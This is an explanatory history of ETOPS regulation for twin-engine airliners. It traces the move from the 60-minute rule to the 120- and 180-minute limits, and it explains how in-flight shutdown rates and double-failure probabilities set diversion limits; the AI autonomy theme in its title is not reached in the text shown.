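# ETOPS: How Twin-Engine Airliners Earned Longer Ocean Flights, and What That Suggests for AI Autonomy

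## Why were twin-engine airliners kept near airports?

ETOPS is the set of rules under which airlines may fly two-engine airliners (twins) far from the nearest usable airport. The letters first stood for "extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes". In its final rule, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2007) applied many of the requirements to some flights by three- and four-engine airliners too, so the letters now stand for "extended operations". Before ETOPS, American regulators kept twins within about an hour's flight of an airport, and aircraft with more engines flew the long ocean crossings. Twins now fly long nonstop routes in every region of the world, including polar routes, according to Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018).

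The old 60-minute limit lengthened flights such as Boston to Paris. After Newfoundland, the direct route crosses about 1,700 nautical miles of ocean before it nears Ireland. Suppose a twin can fly at roughly 400 knots on one engine. Under a 60-minute limit, it must stay within 400 nautical miles of an airport. The middle of the direct route is about 850 nautical miles from both Newfoundland and Ireland, and it is also too far from southern Greenland, so the flight has to bend north. Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes the doglegs that airlines flew to stay within an hour of Iceland or Greenland. By rough measurement on the globe, the detour adds about a hundred nautical miles to a direct flight of 3,000. Under a 180-minute limit, the plane can be up to 1,200 nautical miles from an airport, which lets it fly straight across.

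Trans World Airlines (TWA) flew the first passenger service under ETOPS rules on this route on 1 February 1985, with a Boeing 767 that stayed within 75 minutes of a suitable airport. Even the extra 15 minutes beyond the old 60-minute limit shortened the trip by 76 nautical miles, according to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a law-journal history of the rules.

The number of minutes is the *diversion limit*, the longest permitted flying time to an adequate airport, calculated in still air at the approved speed with one engine stopped. A diversion is any unplanned flight to an airport other than the destination, whether because an engine has failed or a passenger has fallen ill. An *adequate airport* is one that meets the regulator's requirements for landing that aircraft. Because the limit assumes still air, planners can convert it into a distance and draw it on a chart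 before they know the day's wind. A crew that diverts into a headwind may legally fly for longer than the limit.

### From 100 miles to one hour

DeSantis notes that one aim of the U.S. Air Commerce Act of 1926 was to have airports close enough together "to insure gliding to safety". According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), from 1936 an airline seeking approval for an airplane with two piston engines had to show usable fields at least every 100 miles along the route. This kept the airplane within about 50 miles of a field, so the rule was stricter on distance, and applied to fewer airplanes, than the 100-mile radius for all airliners that later summaries often describe. By 1945 the authorities had switched from miles to minutes and required two- and three-engine airplanes to stay within 45 minutes of an adequate airport at normal cruising speed.

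The 60-minute rule dates from April 1953. At that time the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules, and a separate official, the Administrator of Civil Aeronautics, applied them to airlines. (The FAA took over in 1958.) Section 40.62(a) of the Board's *Scheduled Interstate Air Carrier Certification and Operation Rules* (1953) barred airlines from carrying passengers in a two- or three-engine airplane on any route that took it more than one hour from an adequate airport, measured in still air at normal cruising speed with one engine out.

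Part 40 governed scheduled flights within the continental United States, so the Board was thinking at least as much of mountains and desert as of water. By 1963, the rules for scheduled flights abroad had a matching limit. The Administrator could raise or lower the one-hour limit where the terrain, the type of operation or the airplane's performance permitted or required it. Section 40.62(a) later became section 121.161 of the federal aviation regulations, which kept the power to vary the limit, and all of ETOPS grew out of that power.

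Section 40.75 set a looser test for four-engine airplanes. Most of them could fly anywhere if they could still climb at a specified rate with *two* engines out. An airplane that failed this test had to stay within 90 minutes of a landing area, a time the Board calculated with all engines running.

### What the hour rested on

The Civil Aeronautics Board's introduction to its 1953 rules explained its decisions on pilot checks, fuel reserves and landing distances at length, but gave no engine-failure figures to support the one-hour limit. The best-known figures come from later sources. DeSantis reports that in 1952 an aircraft piston engine failed on average once every 4,000 hours, and that a twin would lose both engines on average once every 8,000,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 200 twins, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have one double failure every sixteen years.

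It is worth seeing where the 8,000,000 comes from, because it looks like a calculation and not a count. A twin has two engines running, so it meets a first failure once every 2,000 hours of flight. The chance that the other engine then fails during the following hour is 1 in 4,000. Multiply the two:

2 × (1/4,000) × (1/4,000) = 1/8,000,000 per hour of flight.

So the figure already assumes a one-hour diversion. It also treats the failures as independent, meaning the first doesn't make the second more likely. Bad fuel or a careless mechanic can stop both engines, but the calculation leaves out such shared causes. DeSantis took the numbers from publications of 1983 and 1985, one of them by the Boeing vice-president Richard Taylor, who was pressing the FAA for longer limits at the time. The numbers are a fair guide to how piston engines behaved, but poor evidence of what the Board had in mind.

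Airlines' daily experience also supported the rule. Boeing's four-engine Stratocruiser lost engines so often that people called it "the Boeing trimotor", and one Lockheed Constellation had five engine failures on a single return trip across the North Atlantic. Piston engines became less reliable as they grew more powerful. A big airplane with two engines needed very powerful ones, while the same airplane with four could use smaller engines that failed less often. The four-engine design was safer both because it had more engines and because each one was more reliable, so in 1953 the number of engines was a reasonable guide to safety. The rule restricted airlines little, since few twins had the range for an ocean crossing.

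### Jets, and relief for three engines

Jet airliners made most of this reasoning obsolete within a decade. A jet engine has fewer moving parts than a piston engine, and they rotate instead of moving back and forth. Jet engines also did not become less reliable as they became more powerful. In 1958 the FAA required turbine engines to be overhauled at least every 1,000 hours; by 1968 the interval was 8,000 hours.

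DeSantis reports some figures from Boeing's campaign to sell the three-engine 727 in the early 1960s. He gives the odds of an engine shutdown as 1 in 450 for the piston-engined DC-6, 1 in 1,200 for the Boeing 707 and an expected 1 in 1,600 for the 727, but doesn't say over what stretch of flying. The figures fit together better as the odds that any engine on the airplane stops than as the odds for one engine, which is how he presents them. On that reading, the odds for a single engine would be 1 in 1,800 on the four-engine DC-6 and 1 in 4,800 on both the four-engine 707 and the three-engine 727. Boeing's odds of two independent shutdowns on one 727, 1 in 7,700,000, follow almost exactly from the 1 in 4,800 figure, since there are three possible pairs of engines, each with a chance of 1/4,800 squared.

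If this reading is right, the early jet engine was between two and three times as reliable as the piston engine it replaced, and the 727 did better than the 707 only because it had one fewer engine to fail. For a twin, that improvement would cut the chance of losing both engines within the permitted hour to about a seventh of what it had been. Alternatively, the limit could rise to seven hours at the same risk. The seven-hour figure can't be taken at face value, because an engine also supplies electrical and hydraulic power, and a long flight on one engine leaves time for other things to go wrong. But it gives a rough idea of how much the evidence on engine reliability had changed while the limit stayed at one hour.

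Three-engine jets were the first to benefit. In 1963 the FAA proposed to treat them like four-engine airplanes, citing their performance and "the general dependability of turbine engines". Its main argument was that a three-engine airplane that loses one engine still has two and can fly on just one if another fails. After the change took effect in 1964, the year the 727 entered service, a three-engine airplane could fly more than 90 minutes from an airport if it met the same two-engines-out climb test as a four-engine one. The three-engine wide-body jets of the early 1970s, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011, could serve long routes with too few passengers to fill a Boeing 747.

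That left only twins under the 60-minute rule. The FAA's 2008 history attributes this to "the lack of satisfactory engine reliability", but the 1963 argument suggests a slightly different reason. A twin that loses one engine has only one left, so it cannot pass a test that assumes two failures, however reliable its engines are. Better engines make that situation rarer but no less serious. The Board had also set the limit in minutes without tying it to a failure rate, so when the rate fell, the regulation did not require anyone to review the limit. To exceed it, an airline had to ask for a deviation.

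### Ninety minutes abroad, 75 in the Caribbean

Limits were looser outside the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, published a 90-minute recommendation, also in 1953. ICAO's recommendations bind only the countries that adopt them, and many adopted this one. The 90-minute limit was calculated at an airplane's speed with all engines working, which is faster than its speed on one engine. DeSantis estimates that the ICAO limit allowed roughly twice the distance of the American one.

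ICAO's 90-minute limit may never have been meant for twins. It exempted airplanes that met certain performance requirements with two engines out. No twin can do that, so the common interpretation was that twins could fly under the limit. In 1984 an ICAO official wrote that the limit had been drafted without twins in mind. He was probably right, because it closely resembles a test for airplanes with four or more engines that the Civil Aeronautics Board set in the same year that ICAO set its limit. But by 1984 flying twins under the limit was well established. The Airbus A300, the first wide-body twin, had reached its first airline in 1974, and from 1976 airlines relied on the limit to fly it over the Indian Ocean, the Bay of Bengal and even the North Atlantic.

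Frank Borman, the president of Eastern Airlines, had agreed to buy A300s, and in 1977 he asked the FAA for a limit of at least 75 minutes, reminding it of the ICAO figure. That year the FAA granted its first deviations from section 121.161. Eastern could fly A300s between New York and San Juan under a 75-minute limit, and Air Florida could fly Boeing 737s between New York and Port-au-Prince. The FAA allowed these flights mainly because the region had plenty of airports, good communications and air traffic control, and weather that was seldom extreme. Those reasons would not justify flying a twin-engine aircraft across the North Atlantic, where airports are few, so the FAA needed evidence about the aircraft and the airline.

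### Two approvals, two aims

The system that the FAA built in the 1980s requires two separate approvals. One of them, *type design approval*, is the regulator's finding that a particular combination of airplane and engine is fit for ETOPS, and the manufacturer applies for it. As the FAA described the process in 2007, its engineers first check the airplane's systems for features they expect, such as at least three independent electrical generators and a cargo fire suppression system that lasts through the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. Then they study the engine shutdowns and other serious failures that the combination has had in service, and what the manufacturer has done about the causes.

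*Operational approval* is the regulator's permission for one airline to fly ETOPS with that airplane-engine combination. The FAA examines how the airline maintains its aircraft, plans its flights and trains its crews. An airline needs both approvals, so one with poor maintenance can't fly ETOPS even if its airplane qualifies.

Both serve two aims that the FAA calls "preclude and protect". The first is to prevent failures that would make a crew divert, and the second is to make sure that any diversion ends safely, through measures such as enough fuel for the worst case, a usable airport to land at and electrical power that does not depend on the dead engine. The second aim covers more than engine failure, because an aircraft with a fire on board or a loss of cabin pressure needs a runway however many engines it has. The FAA maintains that its findings on longer limits were "never limited to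 engine reliability alone".

Protection can work even when prevention fails, as happened on a flight in March 2003. United Airlines Flight 842, a Boeing 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles, had a bearing fail in one engine over the Pacific. The crew shut down the engine and flew for 177 minutes on the other, against headwinds, to Kona in Hawaii, where they landed safely.

Much of the history of ETOPS involves documents other than regulations, and their legal force varies. The FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 in 1988 through *advisory circulars*, which describe one acceptable way, but not the only way, to comply with a rule. It made smaller adjustments by *policy letter*, and did not write the system into binding regulation until 2007. The FAA records what each airline may do in that airline's *operations specifications*. When it finds an unsafe condition in a type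 of aircraft or engine, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which operators must obey. European countries made their own decisions, first jointly through the Joint Aviation Authorities and later through the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, and they did not always agree with the FAA. ICAO now uses the name "extended diversion time operations", or EDTO. SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations* describes the same two approvals for EDTO, one for the type design and one for the operation.

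## How did the limit reach 120 and then 180 minutes?

Boeing asked the FAA in 1980 to relax the 60-minute rule. Until then, the agency had let American twins go beyond an hour only in the Caribbean. Boeing was developing the 767, a wide-body twin that entered service in 1982 with enough range to cross the Atlantic. Richard Taylor, a Boeing vice-president, made the case to J. Lynn Helms, the head of the FAA. According to DeSantis, Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed twins on long ocean flights.

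DeSantis tells this story right after describing Boeing's 1980 approach, but Helms didn't take over the FAA until April 1981, so the exchange must have happened later. The wording comes from a 1991 history of Boeing and may be embellished. But Helms was nearly as firm in public. *Aviation Week* quoted him in February 1983 as saying that ocean flights would need three or four engines "for quite some time, and I don't mean only a year or two".

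In September 1983 Helms gave his reason. He said the chief issue was whether one engine could run everything else on the airplane, not engine reliability. He imagined an engine bursting and damaging the aircraft, forcing it to fly between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, where icing is worst. The remaining engine would have to keep the airplane flying, melt the ice, and power the hydraulics, electrical system and instruments. Statistics showing that this engine would almost certainly keep running did not establish that it could do all of this. Helms thought even 60 minutes might be too generous.

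The FAA's staff were already studying the question. They held technical talks with manufacturers in late 1982, and at a conference in Montreal that December they asked for data on engine reliability and fuel consumption. ICAO had set up its own study group the same year. In October 1983 that group said ICAO's 90-minute limit, when applied to twins, was "only guidance material without any rationale to back it up". The group would let a twin go beyond 60 minutes on one engine if the airplane was specifically certified for such flights, the risk of two independent engine failures was acceptably low, the flight met special dispatch requirements, and the airline had its own government's permission.

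Taylor answered Helms with changes to the airplane. In a paper to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London in late 1983, he proposed backup hydraulic and electrical power, ice protection that would work on one engine, and cargo fire suppression that would last through a diversion. He also wanted mechanics to replace parts at fixed intervals, before they failed. Boeing formally applied for a change to the rule at the end of that year. By the time Helms left the FAA in January 1984, the extra electrical power and the fire suppression had reportedly won him over.

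By mid-1984 Boeing was flight-testing a 767 with four generators. The standard airplane had three, one on each engine and one on the *auxiliary power unit* (APU), a small turbine in the tail. The fourth ran off a hydraulic motor and made the 767's electrical power equivalent to that of the three-engine jets on ocean routes.

### TWA flew before the circular

In July 1984 the FAA issued a draft advisory circular that would let a twin fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, or up to 15% longer (138 minutes) if the airline met special requirements. Ford (1985), in *Long Distance Twins*, noted that people in the industry had expected approvals by late 1984, but the FAA did not give notice of its proposals in the *Federal Register* until 6 February 1985. *Safety Topics* (1985), a note in the same journal as Ford's article, reported that these proposals differed in some respects from the draft.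 The FAA issued the final document, Advisory Circular 120-42, on 6 June 1985.

The FAA allowed TWA's Flight 810 from Boston to Paris as a deviation from section 121.161, under the same power it had used for the Caribbean flights in 1977. The flight left on 1 February, so neither publication can have authorised it. FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the circular, did not change this legal basis. It set out only one way of getting approval under section 121.161, so an airline could get approval without following it but still needed a deviation.

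DeSantis describes Flight 810 as the first paying flight under the draft circular. That fairly describes TWA's preparations, because the airline had refitted its 767 to meet the draft's standards. But the flight's limit was 75 minutes, not the draft's 120. The FAA applied the limit already used in the Caribbean to a harsher ocean before it tried a longer one.

Eleven FAA representatives flew to Paris and followed the engine readings on the cockpit displays, while a data link sent engine measurements to the ground. El Al had already carried passengers across the Atlantic in a 767 before Flight 810. Its flight went nonstop from Montreal to Tel Aviv on 27 March 1984 and stayed within 60 minutes of an airport all the way.

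### What the airplane had to have

The systems requirements in the 1985 circular dealt largely with Helms's objection. Each engine on a twin drives a generator, so a crew that loses an engine also loses half of its normal electrical supply, while a three-engine jet would still have two generators running. The circular therefore required twins to have three generators.

Where the APU drove the third generator, the crew had to be able to rely on the APU too. Crews normally leave it off in cruise, so it may be "cold-soaked" after hours in air at about −55°C when they need it. The FAA explained in 2007 that a manufacturer whose design depended on the APU had to show that it would start in that condition and then run reliably for the rest of the flight.

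If cargo catches fire over the ocean, the crew can't land right away, so the suppression system has to control the fire until they reach an airport. The FAA required a 15-minute margin in case the crew had to wait to land or abandon a first attempt, so under a 120-minute limit the system had to last 135 minutes. The FAA also had criteria for ice protection, cabin pressure, flight controls, navigation and communications. Manufacturers had to show by analysis that the system failures one might expect would not prevent a safe landing at the diversion airport.

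### "Fix all problems"

Engineers could judge most of those systems from the design and tests. For the engines, the FAA also wanted a service record, normally at least 250,000 engine-hours on the same type of airplane. That is about what 42 twins accumulate in a year if each flies 3,000 hours. In July 1984 the 767 with Pratt & Whitney's JT9D-7R4 engines, which TWA's airplane had, was at 276,920 engine-hours, and the version with General Electric's CF6-80A was at 191,400.

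The circular set no maximum shutdown rate. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, confirms that between 1985 and 1989 the agency approved airplanes under the original circular "without a defined propulsion system reliability standard". DeSantis instead writes that the 1984 draft already set a numerical limit. But his footnote for that limit cites the 1988 circular, so he probably attributed the later standard to the earlier document.

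The FAA used what it called a "fix all problems" approach instead of applying a number. Its engineers traced the cause of every engine shutdown the airplane-engine combination had had in service, and of other serious system failures. For each cause, they then chose a remedy that should prevent a recurrence, which could be a redesigned part, a new inspection or a change in how the crew operated the engine.

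The FAA collected these remedies in the *configuration, maintenance and procedures (CMP) document*, the standard that every airplane of that combination had to meet before it could fly ETOPS. The document consists mostly of references to manufacturers' service bulletins, service letters and maintenance manuals, plus the minimum equipment the systems review had shown to be necessary. Legally, it amends the airplane's type design, much as an approval for automatic landing in fog does. Two 767s could therefore leave the factory identical, but only the one whose owner had carried out everything in the document could fly ETOPS.

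The approach suited the evidence available in 1985. At the shutdown rate the FAA later accepted for 120-minute flights, 250,000 engine-hours would produce only about twelve shutdowns, and one or two more or fewer would change the rate noticeably. The FAA acknowledged in 2003 that such rates are seldom stable until a fleet passes one or two million engine-hours. For small fleets, it advised concentrating on individual events. Engineers can learn a great deal from twelve shutdowns by finding out why each one happened.

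The method's weakness is that engineers can fix only faults that have already appeared. It also gave the FAA no point at which to stop requiring fixes, because every fleet continues to have engine shutdowns. FAA staff regularly reviewed each approved combination, and when new problems appeared, they routinely made the manufacturer revise the CMP document. An airline could bring its whole fleet up to the standard and then find that the standard had changed.

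### Two years over the ocean

Engineers had many problems to fix early on. An FAA official admitted to being "a little surprised at the frequency of engine problems in the first six months". In three cases, poor maintenance caused an oil shortage that forced the crew to shut down an engine. One of these cases began when mechanics failed to tighten an accessory on a gearbox.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737-200 under the 120-minute limit in December 1985, and the Boeing 757, Airbus A310 and Airbus A300-600 in 1986. ICAO added guidance on ETOPS to its international standards that year.

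DeSantis reports that airlines made 13,000 ETOPS flights between May 1985 and December 1986, with 25 reported problems. The crew turned back or diverted in 21 cases and continued to the destination in the other four. Only six of the problems arose while the airplane was more than an hour from an airport. In his footnotes, DeSantis credits the count to a 1985 Boeing publication, which is too early to include the 1986 flights. The page numbers he gives continue from his citation of a 1987 review by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so the figures probably come from that review.

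On these figures, about one flight in 620 turned back or diverted, and about one in 2,200 did so because of a problem beyond the first hour. By 1990 the 767 alone was making more than 4,000 ETOPS flights a month, which at the same rate would mean six or seven turn-backs or diversions. DeSantis doesn't say how many of the 25 problems involved engines. Still, the count shows that crews would need the backup generators, fuel reserves and diversion airports fairly often, whatever the chance of losing both engines.

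The FAA Administrator asked for the review behind these figures, *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft* (Simpson and Ausrotas, 1987). It covered every kind of emergency that makes a crew want to land early, including fires, sick passengers, low fuel and loss of cabin pressure. It treated the loss of both engines on a twin as catastrophic, because a forced landing away from an airport would very probably kill people.

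In DeSantis's account, their sharpest practical criticism was that the FAA set the limit in still-air minutes, while the fire suppression system lasts for a fixed amount of actual time. Headwinds could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more. For an airplane that flies at 400 knots on one engine, a 67-knot headwind would lengthen a 120-minute diversion to 144 minutes. A suppression system built for 135 minutes would run out nine minutes before landing. The critics warned that the inconsistency "would not stand serious scrutiny by lawyers" after an accident.

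Simpson and Ausrotas also found no clear statement of how anyone was assessing the risk of ETOPS. They thought the two risk models from ICAO's study group lacked rigor and detail. The FAA also didn't require airlines to fly a test diversion on one engine. Some airlines had done so voluntarily and discovered problems that needed correcting. Simpson and Ausrotas thought it odd that passengers might be on board the first time a crew actually flew an approved diversion procedure.

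The report criticized the FAA for being unable to show systematically how safe the flights were, but it did not find them unsafe. The FAA at first refused to release the report when the Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency released it in April 1988, a year after it was finished.

### The circular of December 1988

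By then the FAA was considering a limit of 180 minutes. The 120-minute limit still kept twins from flying between the American mainland and Hawaii. On the northern Atlantic routes, planners relied on Keflavik in Iceland and Søndre Strømfjord in Greenland, and when bad weather closed them a twin had to fly further south. A longer limit would also let a crew in an emergency pass over a nearby airport with poor weather and land at a better one further on.

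The manufacturers submitted records showing that no JT9D-7R4 had shut down while a 767 was more than an hour from an airport between September 1985 and May 1987. The same was true of General Electric's engines, although the CF6-80A had shut down 27 times during other flying. The zeros are limited evidence, because airplanes spend only a small part of their hours that far out, and the other 27 shutdowns may have had causes that could also arise over the ocean. Jerald Davis of the FAA's flight standards office also pointed out in 1987 that no combination of airframe and engine had yet reached a million engine-hours. "The carriers are doing a good job, but the record needs to be expanded," he said.

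In January 1988 three 767s diverted with engine trouble in four days, two of them on ETOPS flights. One TWA crew flying from London to St. Louis shut down an engine, diverted to Goose Bay in Labrador and later found metal chips in the oil filter. Even so, the next month the FAA's new Administrator, Allan McArtor, told his staff to speed up their work and finish by the fall.

On 30 December 1988, the FAA replaced the old circular with Advisory Circular 120-42A. It set up three levels of approval, at 75, 120 and 180 minutes, and dropped the 15% extension to 138 minutes. The FAA restored that extension in 1994 for airlines that needed a limit between 120 and 180 minutes. The new circular also introduced a numerical standard, which the first one lacked. To qualify for 180 minutes, an airframe-engine combination had to keep its shutdown rate at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, compared with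 about 0.05 for 120 minutes.

When an airframe-engine combination's shutdown rate was low enough for 120 minutes but not for 180, the FAA still examined the cause of each shutdown and wrote the remedies into the CMP document. The manufacturer had to show that these remedies would bring the rate down to the 180-minute standard. After a year of 120-minute service, the combination could move up to 180. An airline normally needed its own year of experience at 120 minutes as well.

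The FAA addressed some of the MIT criticisms in the new circular. It based the 180-minute standard on an explicit risk model and required airlines to make at least one validation flight before approval. But it continued to measure the limit in still air.

American Airlines flew a 767-300ER from Dallas to Hawaii as a validation flight in January 1989. By April the FAA had given American the first airline approval for 180 minutes. The airline had already been flying ETOPS on the Atlantic, so the required year at 120 minutes did not delay its approval.

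### Why airlines objected, and the 1990 memorandum

With a numerical standard in place, airlines had a stronger case against the constant revisions to the CMP document. Several objected that the FAA kept ordering them to upgrade airplanes it had already approved, and that they had no say in the changes. They had to buy the parts and take the airplanes out of service to fit them. In its 2003 account, the FAA conceded that requiring such upgrades without prior public review had placed "an undue burden on operators".

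On 3 April 1990 the managers of the two FAA directorates responsible for airplanes and engines signed an internal memorandum that stopped the FAA from adding to the CMP requirements for an approved combination unless the combination was missing its reliability target or some other unsafe condition arose. Even then, the FAA would have to issue an airworthiness directive, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking public comments first. Manufacturers could still offer improvements through service bulletins, and airlines could choose whether to adopt them.

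The FAA could still revise a CMP document to add a new airplane-engine combination, correct a mistake or approve an optional alternative. Because airlines had already worked through several revisions, the FAA agreed with them and the manufacturers on a "baseline" version for each approved combination. The airlines committed to bringing their ETOPS fleets up to that baseline, and any later requirement had to go through the new procedure.

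Before 1990, the FAA could respond to a single shutdown by setting a requirement for every ETOPS airplane of that type. After the change, an airline could legally leave a known cause of shutdowns uncorrected if the fleet was meeting its target and the fault did not amount to an unsafe condition. There is little sign that this did harm. The FAA reported in 2003 that ETOPS fleets were consistently achieving shutdown rates of 0.01 or less, half the maximum for 180 minutes. Better engines explain some of that, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid shutdowns. Still, the memorandum made the numerical standard much more important, because the FAA's power to demand further repairs now depended partly on the shutdown rate.

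## How does a shutdown rate become a time limit?

The standard the FAA adopted in December 1988 ties each diversion limit to an *in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate*, the number of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. A twin accumulates two engine-hours for every hour it flies. A lower rate allows a longer limit, because a crew that has lost one engine depends on the other for the whole diversion.

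### What counts as a shutdown

Airlines and regulators have argued over which events should count as in-flight shutdowns. PilotsCafe's *In-flight shutdown (IFSD)*, a page on a reference site for pilots, reproduces the definition in the federal aviation regulations. An event counts if an engine stops functioning while the airplane is airborne and is shut down, whatever the cause. The engine may have broken, iced up or sucked in a foreign object, or the crew may have switched it off as a precaution while it was still running. The rate therefore includes some engines that could have kept going if the crew had needed them.

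An engine stuck at idle doesn't count as a shutdown. Some people argued that it should, because it produces no usable thrust for the rest of the flight. The FAA replied in 2007 that it had never counted such events, since the crew had not physically shut the engine down. An idling engine can still drive its generator, so the crew is better off than with a dead one. But the shutdown rate leaves out these events even though the crew has only one engine with usable thrust to reach an airport.

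The opposite problem arises when a compressor stall, a disturbance in the airflow through an engine, makes the engine stop responding to the throttle. A pilot can sometimes fix this by switching the engine's start control off and on again. Even a brief switch-off counts as a shutdown, including when the engine then runs normally to the destination. If the engine flames out and its control system relights it immediately, the event doesn't count, because the FAA treats relighting as part of the engine's certified operation. Adding automatic relight could therefore lower a fleet's shutdown rate even if its engines flame out as often as before.

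European regulators use nearly the same definition but start counting earlier. EASA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010) includes any shutdown after the takeoff decision speed, beyond which a crew would normally continue the takeoff. The FAA counts only shutdowns after liftoff.

Regulators still receive reports of the events they leave out of the shutdown rate. Section 121.374 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, requires an airline to report within 96 hours any case in which a crew could not control an engine or get the thrust they wanted. A manufacturer seeking type design approval based on a service record must list these cases alongside the shutdowns.

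### Counting over twelve months

The FAA uses a 12-month rolling average. Each month, analysts add the latest month's shutdowns and engine-hours to the totals and drop those from the same month a year earlier. The FAA gives the example of 100 twins that each fly 10 hours a day. Together they accumulate 2,000 engine-hours a day, or 730,000 a year. If they have seven shutdowns in that year, the rate is

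7 ÷ 730,000 × 1,000 = 0.0096 per 1,000 engine-hours.

An eighth shutdown would take the fleet to 0.011, and it would stay in the average for a year.

For type design approval, the FAA looks at the shutdown rate across the *world fleet*, meaning every airplane with the same combination of airframe and engine, regardless of operator or route. A 767 on a short domestic flight counts toward the same rate as one over the Atlantic. This gives engineers far more data than ocean flights alone would, but most of it may come from flights unlike those over the ocean.

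Boeing wanted the FAA to divide the number of shutdowns by hours in flight, since the rate concerns shutdowns in flight. The FAA kept engine-hours, which the industry already tracked when ETOPS began in 1985. Engines also run while an airplane taxis, so using engine-hours makes the rate slightly lower.

### The thresholds

The 2007 rule turned the 1988 circular's approximate figures into firmer limits and added one for diversions beyond 180 minutes. All rates in this table are per 1,000 engine-hours.

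| Diversion limit | World-fleet rate needed for type design approval | World-fleet rate to maintain afterwards | Airline's own rate above which it must investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05, then 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A rate of 0.05 means one shutdown in every 20,000 engine-hours, 0.02 means one in 50,000, and 0.01 means one in 100,000. A special 207-minute limit for the North Pacific uses the same thresholds as the 180-minute limit, although European regulators wanted the FAA to require 0.01 for it.

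The 120-minute threshold of 0.05 is a temporary allowance for a fleet with known faults and known remedies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 25*, which sets out what an airplane needs for ETOPS, keeps the 1988 requirement for corrective actions that would bring a fleet above 0.02 down to that rate. Once every ETOPS airline has carried them out, the world fleet is expected to stay at or below 0.02 under section 21.4 of the same code.

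The FAA normally requires 250,000 engine-hours from manufacturers that apply based on service experience, as it did in 1985, though it can accept fewer if there are compensating factors. EASA normally asks for 100,000 engine-hours for a new engine and 50,000 for a derivative of an existing one, plus 12 months of service in either case.

The FAA also kept its older practice of finding a remedy for each shutdown, with some exceptions. The manufacturer doesn't have to correct a cause if the world-fleet rate is already at or below 0.02 for approval up to 180 minutes, or 0.01 for approval beyond that. It is also exempt if it can't identify a cause or if no remedy is technically feasible.

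The last column of the table applies to each airline separately. If an airline's ETOPS-approved fleet exceeds the rate shown, section 121.374 requires the airline to review its operations comprehensively for systematic errors and for causes that could affect more than one engine. It has 30 days to report the results to the FAA. The FAA set the rates for 180 minutes and beyond higher than the world-fleet limits because airlines already investigate every shutdown. The review is for airlines whose normal program has failed to keep the rate down, but in a small fleet a single shutdown can trigger a review.

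### The chance of losing both engines

To see why a lower rate justifies a longer limit, take an eight-hour flight by a twin with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is 0.00002 per engine-hour. Two engines run for eight hours each, so the chance that one shuts down is

2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100 flights.

Now suppose that this happens at the worst possible point, when the nearest adequate airport is the full 180 minutes away. The other engine has to run for three more hours, and the chance that it shuts down in that time is

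3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.

If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities, about 1.92 in 100 million flights. Pierre Sprey, whom Defense Daily introduced as a statistical expert, got the same figure for a three-hour diversion. The article describes it as a chance per hour of engine operation, but it matches the calculation for one eight-hour flight.

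The table below repeats the calculation for other time limits. The first row applies the old 60-minute rule to the piston engine of 1952, which failed once every 4,000 hours according to DeSantis's figures.

| Shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion limit | Chance of a first shutdown | Chance of a second during the diversion | Chance of both, per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
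| 0.25 | 60 minutes | 1 in 250 | 1 in 4,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 120 minutes | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 180 minutes | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 16,667 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 330 minutes | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 18,182 | 0.9 |

The flight with the longest limit is the safest. Its engines are so reliable that, after one stops, the other is less likely to stop in five and a half hours than the remaining engine in the 120-minute case is in two. Even after corrections bring the 120-minute fleet's shutdown rate down to 0.02, its risk is still higher, at 1.3 in 100 million. A route that needs a 330-minute limit would probably take longer than eight hours, but doubling the flying time only doubles the risk, to about 1.8 in 100 million.

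For a flight of *T* hours, a diversion of *t* hours and a shutdown rate of *r* per engine-hour, the risk is 2 × *T* × *t* × *r*². The rate is squared because both engines have to fail, so if engineers halve it, regulators can multiply the diversion time by four and leave the risk unchanged. Halving a rate of 0.02 to 0.01 would extend a three-hour limit to 12 hours. At 400 knots, a plane would cover 4,800 nautical miles in that time, much farther from an airport than any airline route goes.

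These chances are small even across the whole industry. The FAA reported more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day worldwide by 2004. If every flight lasted eight hours, had a shutdown rate of 0.02, and was always three hours from a diversion airport, independent failures would stop both engines on one flight about every 140 years, and a single engine would shut down on one flight about every three days.

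### The Exposure Index

The calculation above places every failure at the most remote point of the route. Real flights spend much of their time closer to an airport. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA criticized its existing approach for ignoring this. For a fixed shutdown rate, the approach limited only the maximum distance from an airport. It therefore treated an airplane that briefly reached the 180-minute line the same as one that stayed near it for hours. It also ignored the extra risk of longer flights when a manufacturer increased an airplane's fuel capacity.

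The FAA proposed an alternative, the ETOPS Exposure Index:

Exposure Index = route length × average diversion distance × shutdown rate².

Route length multiplied by average diversion distance gives what the FAA called the "footprint area" of the route. Its example has a route of 5,500 nautical miles, an average diversion distance of 800 nautical miles for a 180-minute limit, and a shutdown rate of 0.02:

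5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760.

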